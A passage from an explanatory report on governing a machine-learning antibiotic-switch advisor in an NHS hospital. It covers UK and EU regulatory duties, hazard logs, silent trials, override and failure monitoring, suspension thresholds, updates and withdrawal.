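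Official sources disagree about how binding the standards are. The AI and Digital Regulations Service describes DCB0160 as mandatory for NHS organisations. NHS England describes a weaker duty to "have regard to" both standards, which normally means that a hospital must consider them and have a good reason for any departure. The weaker version is probably correct, because NHS England also explains how the law has changed. New standards have been able to bind hospitals since July 2025 and IT suppliers since February 2026, but the 2018 versions keep their old status until NHS England revises them. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for its consultation on the revision.

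NHS England also held 11 focus groups in 2025. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, but they thought enforcement was too weak and that the requirements had gaps on AI and on monitoring after launch. A hospital could therefore follow DCB0160 and still have only a minimal plan for detecting a decline in its software's performance.

The contract can fill some of these gaps. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA had set up a year earlier, published 44 recommendations. Recommendation 28 is that contracts should state which risk controls the maker will deliver and which the hospital will, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. HTN reports the Commission's warning that frontline staff could otherwise be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

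Besides the terms on disclosure and logs described earlier, this hospital's contract should require the supplier to notify it of every update and allow it to stop using the software without paying a penalty. A hospital that has to keep paying for software after switching it off has a reason to leave it on.

The government responded to the Commission on 6 October 2026. The MHRA accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), but the response did not immediately change the law. Some products may end up with less regulation, as techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that the Commission wants to clarify when certain low-risk decision support tools are not medical devices. If a simple switch alert fell into that group, the hospital's work under DCB0160 would be the main check on it.

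### The hazard log

The hospital's clinical safety officer must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says the job can include running hazard workshops and judging the evidence that the hospital has reduced a risk or has good reason to accept it. A workshop on the switch might include a junior doctor, a pharmacist, someone who maintains the electronic record and a ward nurse, who is the most likely of them to mention the paper charts.

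The hospital's log might include these entries:

| What could go wrong | Cause | Control | How the hospital tests the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software recommends tablets for a patient who is vomiting | Nurses record vomiting on paper | The screen states that the software has no information about vomiting, and asks whether the patient has kept food down | A pharmacist compares 30 accepted recommendations with the paper charts |
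| The software recommends tablets for a patient with meningitis | The diagnosis is in a typed note that the software cannot read | The software makes no recommendation when the drug and dose suggest meningitis | The maker runs the software on past meningitis cases from this hospital |
| A patient looks stable because nobody has taken measurements | The software counts missing readings as normal | The screen shows when staff took the last reading | The team compares wards that measure often with wards that don't |
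| A patient stays on the drip for days after the software advises waiting | Doctors treat the advice as a reason to skip their daily review | Ward doctors review every patient on the drip, whatever the software advises | The team checks a random sample of these patients each week |

"The clinician will check" is an easy entry to write in the third column, but a log full of such entries makes the prescriber the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues warned about. The fourth column helps to prevent this because somebody has to find out whether the control works.

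### Why the prescriber cannot be the only check

Oversight of the switch involves three jobs. The prescriber checks the advice for one patient. The stewardship team looks for patterns among many patients. The hospital's managers and the maker monitor the system itself, including its data, its updates and how it has performed elsewhere.

Professional guidance is mostly about the prescriber. The General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the prescriptions they sign, and expects them to prescribe only when they know enough about the patient's health. Using AI does not change this. The Council's core guidance, *Good medical practice*, also requires doctors to raise a concern when a poor system or policy puts patients at risk. So a junior doctor who discovers that the software misses vomiting must report the problem as well as override the software for her own patient. The hospital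 has to tell her where to report it and make sure someone reads the report.

One reason her check may fail is lack of time. In the Imperial experiment, prescribers took about two and a half minutes per written case. At that speed, checking 120 patients would take five hours of doctors' time every day, not including visits to the bedside. Doctors across all the wards can manage that on a quiet weekday, but the checks probably won't happen at a weekend, when one doctor covers several wards.

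More time wouldn't help doctors notice a flaw that shows only across many patients. Suppose doctors follow 200 recommendations a month to switch patients from a drip to oral antibiotics, and 4% of these switches fail, with the patient back on the drip within a week. The maker then updates the software, and the new version misjudges patients on steroids, which can hide a fever. Forty of the 200 patients take steroids, and eight more of them now fail each month. The failure rate doubles to 8% overall and rises from 4% to 24% among patients on steroids.

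If 60 doctors share these 200 switches equally, each doctor sees one extra failure every seven or eight months and would reasonably put it down to bad luck. The stewardship team sees 16 failures in a month instead of eight, and can sort them by ward, infection and other medicines until it notices the link with steroids.

The team could also miss a rarer flaw. If it causes one extra failure a month at each of 20 hospitals, only the maker or the regulator can see the 20 cases together, and only if hospitals report them. Many clinicians don't know that the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme already takes reports about AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, a summary of the 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence. The Commission's recommendation 18 asks for clearer ways to report and share such information.

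### What European law expects of overseers

The EU's AI Act does not bind an English hospital, but it describes what overseers need in more detail than British law does. Article 14 is mainly addressed to the maker of a high-risk system, who has to design it so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is going wrong
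- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output in a particular case
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

In a hospital, different people have these abilities. Any prescriber can override the advice for her own patient but shouldn't be able to switch the system off for everyone. The stewardship lead may need to switch it off on a Sunday, and needs a way to do so without waiting for the supplier's office to open.

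Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also tell staff before introducing the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately.

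Six months is too short for this purpose, since a patient in England normally has three years to bring a claim. A larger weakness is that Article 26 doesn't mention time for oversight. A hospital could train a doctor, give her full authority to override the software, and leave her only twenty seconds for each patient. "Support" arguably includes enough time to do the job, but an understaffed hospital has a reason to read the word narrowly.

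These duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, which under EU rules include most software that informs treatment decisions. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the date from August 2027. The duties may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that these Articles should no longer apply directly to medical devices. A British maker that sells in Germany has to plan for Article 14 anyway, and an English hospital could ask it for the same features now.

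### A silent trial

Before prescribers see any of the software's advice, the hospital should run it silently for about eight weeks. The software produces recommendations every morning, but only its evaluators can see them. This shows whether it works on local patients with local data. The hospital shouldn't assume it will, since the Imperial model flagged far more patients in its prospective data.

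Two infection specialists judge a random sample of patients from the full record, including the paper charts, without knowing what the software recommended. The sample has to include patients whom the software would have left on the drip, because otherwise nobody will find those who could have come off it.

Suppose the software recommends a switch for 40 of the 120 patients on a typical day. Over the eight weeks the specialists judge 100 patients from this group and find that 85 are ready for tablets. They also judge 100 from the group with advice to wait, and find that ten are ready. It would be a mistake to conclude that the software finds 85 of every 95 ready patients, or 89%, because the second group is twice as large. On a typical day the numbers are:

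- 85% of 40, or 34 ready patients whom the software finds
- 10% of 80, or 8 ready patients whom it misses

So it finds 34 of 42, or 81%. It also recommends a switch for six patients a day when the specialists would not, and the hazard log should record who will catch those six recommendations.

The specialists will sometimes disagree, since many cases have no clear right answer. The hospital can report those cases separately and count an error only when both specialists think the software was wrong. It should also use these weeks to measure how late its doctors switch patients and how often switches fail, as a baseline for later results.

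A silent trial can't show how prescribers will react to the advice. The next step is therefore to launch the software on a few wards and give similar wards the same training without it. The Commission has proposed a similar approach nationally. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new AI models would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation if they performed well. HTN adds that hospitals would need to show they were ready for this early use.

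Ross and colleagues add that a test of their ranked list would have to show that the ranking itself is useful. For this hospital, that means measuring days on the drip for every patient on a ward, including those the team never reviewed.

### What to count after the launch

Prescribers should give a reason whenever they override the advice. Five choices are probably enough: the patient is not improving, the patient cannot take tablets, the infection needs the drip, no oral drug is suitable, or there is another reason. The team should count overrides of advice to switch separately from overrides of advice to wait, because caution affects the two differently.

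The reasons prescribers give can also reveal drift, meaning that a system's advice gets worse because conditions have changed. Suppose the bacteria behind most local kidney infections become resistant to the usual tablet. Patients' temperatures and pulses recover as before, so a system that uses only vital signs will keep recommending the switch to tablets. The first sign of the problem may be that more prescribers choose "no suitable oral drug". If prescribers don't notice the resistance, the first sign will be a rise in failed switches.

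Guidelines also change, and outdated criteria are harder to notice. If new evidence supports switching to tablets earlier for some bloodstream infections, the software and the specialists checking it may both keep using the old rule, so their agreement would not reveal the problem. One member of the stewardship team should be responsible for comparing the criteria with national guidance at least once a year and whenever the guidance changes.

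The team also has to count failed switches and missed patients. A switch could count as failed if the patient goes back on the drip within a week, or is readmitted with the same infection within 30 days. Missed patients are those who were ready for tablets while the software advised waiting. Nobody will report them, so the team has to look for them, for example by reviewing ten patients a week, chosen at random from those for whom the software advised waiting.

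All of these results should be available by age, sex, ethnicity, main language, ward and major illness. The team can learn almost nothing from one failed switch out of ten in a month, so for small groups it will have to combine a year's figures or ask the maker to combine figures from several hospitals. Missing data can be a bigger problem. Ross and colleagues found that their model performed broadly consistently across ethnic groups, but in their London hospital data, ethnicity was unknown for 28.7% of admissions. A hospital with records like these could fail some groups without its monthly report showing it.

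### Two wards with the same override rate

Suppose two wards each receive 100 recommendations to switch, and doctors on each ward override five. Specialists then review every case and mark the recommendations that were clearly wrong.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to switch | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides | 5 | 5 |
| Clearly wrong recommendations | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that doctors overrode | 4 | 1 |
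| Wrong recommendations that doctors followed | 0 | 19 |

The doctors on Ward A follow the advice because it is usually good, and they notice when it is wrong. Those on Ward B override one wrong recommendation in 20, the same proportion as if they picked five cases at random. Perhaps Ward B has many patients with chronic lung disease, for whom the software works badly, and too few doctors to investigate the problem. A monthly report that listed only the override rate would show 5% for both wards.

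The hospital can tell the wards apart without reviewing all 200 cases. If a specialist checks 20 randomly chosen recommendations that the doctors on Ward B followed, she will find four clear errors on average, and the chance that she finds none is below 1%. On Ward A she will find none. It takes less work to check the logs for how often the prescriber opened the patient's record before accepting, but this is weaker evidence, because a doctor who didn't open it may have come straight from the bedside.

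### When to suspend the system, and who decides

The hospital should agree on a suspension threshold before launch, when nobody has yet had to defend the purchase. If 4% of its 200 monthly switches normally fail, it expects eight failures a month. It might decide to review the system urgently at 14 failures in a month and suspend it at 17.

If nothing has changed, chance will produce 14 or more failures in about one month in 32, and 17 or more in about one month in 330. If the true rate has doubled, the count will reach 14 in roughly three months out of four, and 17 in slightly more than two months out of five. So in the earlier example, the faulty update would probably cause a review in its first month but might not cause a suspension. Reviewers would find nine or ten failures among the 40 patients on steroids, when the hospital expected one or two, and the team could stop the recommendations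 for those patients only.

The hospital should suspend the system the same day, without waiting for the monthly count, if a patient dies or goes to intensive care after a prescriber followed advice that was wrong for a reason the prescriber couldn't see. The system should stay suspended until the clinical safety officer knows whether other patients are at risk.

These rules cover only switches that go badly. On their own, they would give the hospital a worried prescriber's bias towards delay, because a system that always recommended waiting would never reach the threshold. The hospital therefore needs a rule for delay as well. The system is failing if, for three months, patients on the wards with the software stay on the drip longer after meeting the criteria than patients there did before the launch.

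Suspending this kind of software is fairly safe. The wards go back to daily reviews with UKHSA's one-page form, and the usual downside is that some patients switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics later than they might have. This supports a low threshold for suspending it, though this would be a worse idea for software that detects sepsis.

No standard settles in detail who may stop a system at each stage. The table gives one workable arrangement.

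| Stage | Who has to know what | Who may stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The clinical safety officer knows the maker's hazards, and the managers know what data the contract gives them | The clinical safety officer, by refusing to approve the safety case |
| Silent trial | The stewardship team knows how often the advice is wrong for local patients | The stewardship lead |
| Routine use | Prescribers know what the software leaves out, and the stewardship team knows about failures, overrides and missed patients | A prescriber for her own patient; the stewardship lead for a ward or a group of patients; the clinical safety officer or medical director for the hospital |
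| Update | The clinical safety officer knows what has changed and how the maker tested it | The clinical safety officer, by delaying the update |
| Withdrawal | Every ward knows the date and what will replace the software | The medical director |

The stewardship lead should be able to stop the software without asking permission, because a hospital that has to hold a committee meeting first will usually stop it too late. Restarting it should require the clinical safety officer's agreement.

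### Updates and withdrawal

An update can change the advice overnight, as in the steroid example. The Commission's recommendation 6 would let makers agree in advance with the regulator which changes they may make, and within what limits. That would speed up improvements, but the regulator can't test the new version on this hospital's patients. The clinical safety officer should review the hazard log against the maker's list of changes. The hospital should then run the new version silently beside the old one for a week or two and review the patients for whom the two versions give different advice.

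DCB0160 also applies when a hospital retires a system. A hospital may have good reason to withdraw software that has harmed no one. If late switching has not fallen after a year, for example, the hospital is paying for licences and monitoring without benefiting patients. Managers who chose the product may be slow to admit this, so the contract and the launch plan should both set a date for deciding whether to continue.

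Doctors may have lost the habit of looking for ready patients themselves, so the hospital can withdraw the software from one ward at a time and remind them of the national criteria. It should also keep the logs, the hazard log and a record of which version ran on which dates, because an investigator may need to reconstruct a recommendation after the supplier has gone out of business.

### Cost, staffing and paperwork

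Stewardship teams may object that they are already too small to review their patients, and that reviewing the software would add to their work. In the silent trial, two specialists each judge 200 patients at about ten minutes per patient, which takes about 67 hours in total. In routine use, suppose that each week the team reviews 20 sampled patients (just over three hours), four people meet for half an hour (two hours of staff time), and someone spends four hours on the data and the hazard log. That adds up to a little over nine hours a week, or about a quarter of a full-time post.

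Giving a patient three intravenous doses a day takes an hour of nursing time if each dose occupies two nurses for ten minutes. The hospital has about 840 patient-days of intravenous treatment a week. If the software prevented ten of them, or 1.2%, it would save as much nursing time as monitoring takes. The time saved would be the nurses' rather than the pharmacist's, and this comparison leaves out the licence and the work of connecting the software to the hospital's records. Even so, the time needed for monitoring doesn't look prohibitive if the software works. The larger uncertainty is whether the software would prevent any days of intravenous treatment, which no trial of a machine-learning system for the switch to oral antibiotics has measured.

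Some of the monitoring also helps patients directly. If the pharmacist reviews the sampled patients the same day, any missed patient she finds can switch that afternoon.

*Implementation of artificial intelligence-based decision support systems for antibiotic prescribing in hospitals* (Tokgöz, Albrecht and Dockweiler, 2025) reports what German experts think such systems need to succeed. The researchers used the Delphi method, the same kind of repeated survey that produced the British switch criteria. They invited 511 people, of whom 77 completed the first round and 36 the second. The panel agreed on the importance of 34 factors. Among the organisational ones, it ranked computers and other equipment highest, followed by training for users and the hospital's willingness to change.

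In the panel's second round, 58% thought that financial incentives were essential for success, at least to some degree, and 39% thought they were not. The question was about rewards for using AI, not about who would pay for the staff to check it, so the result doesn't show that oversight is cheap.

The experts ranked a noticeable benefit to the user as the most important personal factor, just ahead of trust. A prescriber who has to fill in a page for every override will get less benefit from the software, and may start accepting its advice to avoid the form. This is a good reason to keep the list of override reasons to five and to give most of the monitoring work to the team and the managers.

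The panel also strongly agreed that software should give direct instructions on exactly what to do and that qualified people should validate the results. These two aims are in tension, because the more the software's advice is worded like an order, the harder it is to keep up the habit of checking it.

Tokgöz and colleagues acknowledge that stewardship staff dominated the panel. Only six of the 36 panellists rated their own knowledge of AI decision support as high or very high, and many couldn't judge how far hospitals had already put these factors into practice. The study is therefore better evidence of what antibiotic specialists want than of what works.

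Evidence from hospitals is limited but consistent with this. Tokgöz and colleagues describe an Austrian hospital where an attempt to introduce decision support failed because its developers did not know how the hospital worked. The project could continue only after changes. In two Swiss hospitals, clinicians were more willing to accept a stewardship system once they could see how it reached its recommendations. Haris Shuaib, who runs a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, told the MHRA that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Imperial results make the claim believable.

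None of this shows that a formal oversight programme improves patients' outcomes. In *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, Mustafa, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies of AI for hospital infections and found that only nine dealt with implementation or workflow. They report no randomised trials, but this seems to reflect a narrow search, since the INSPIRE and Taiwanese trials were published within the dates they covered. Their finding that few studies followed a system's performance over time is more convincing, so the case for monitoring rests mostly on reasoning about which problems would go unnoticed without it.

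The burden will also grow if the Commission's recommendations become law, because hospitals will have to collect and respond to more performance data, as Mondaq notes. The focus groups on the NHS standards asked for requirements that match the level of risk, and the Commission wants a national toolbox and a shared collection of good practice so that hospitals don't each have to invent their own plan. Until those exist, a hospital that cannot spare a quarter of a post should probably choose a simpler system. A list of fixed criteria like Nijmegen's still needs checks for failed switches and missed patients, but staff can read all of the criteria, and they won't change unless somebody edits them.
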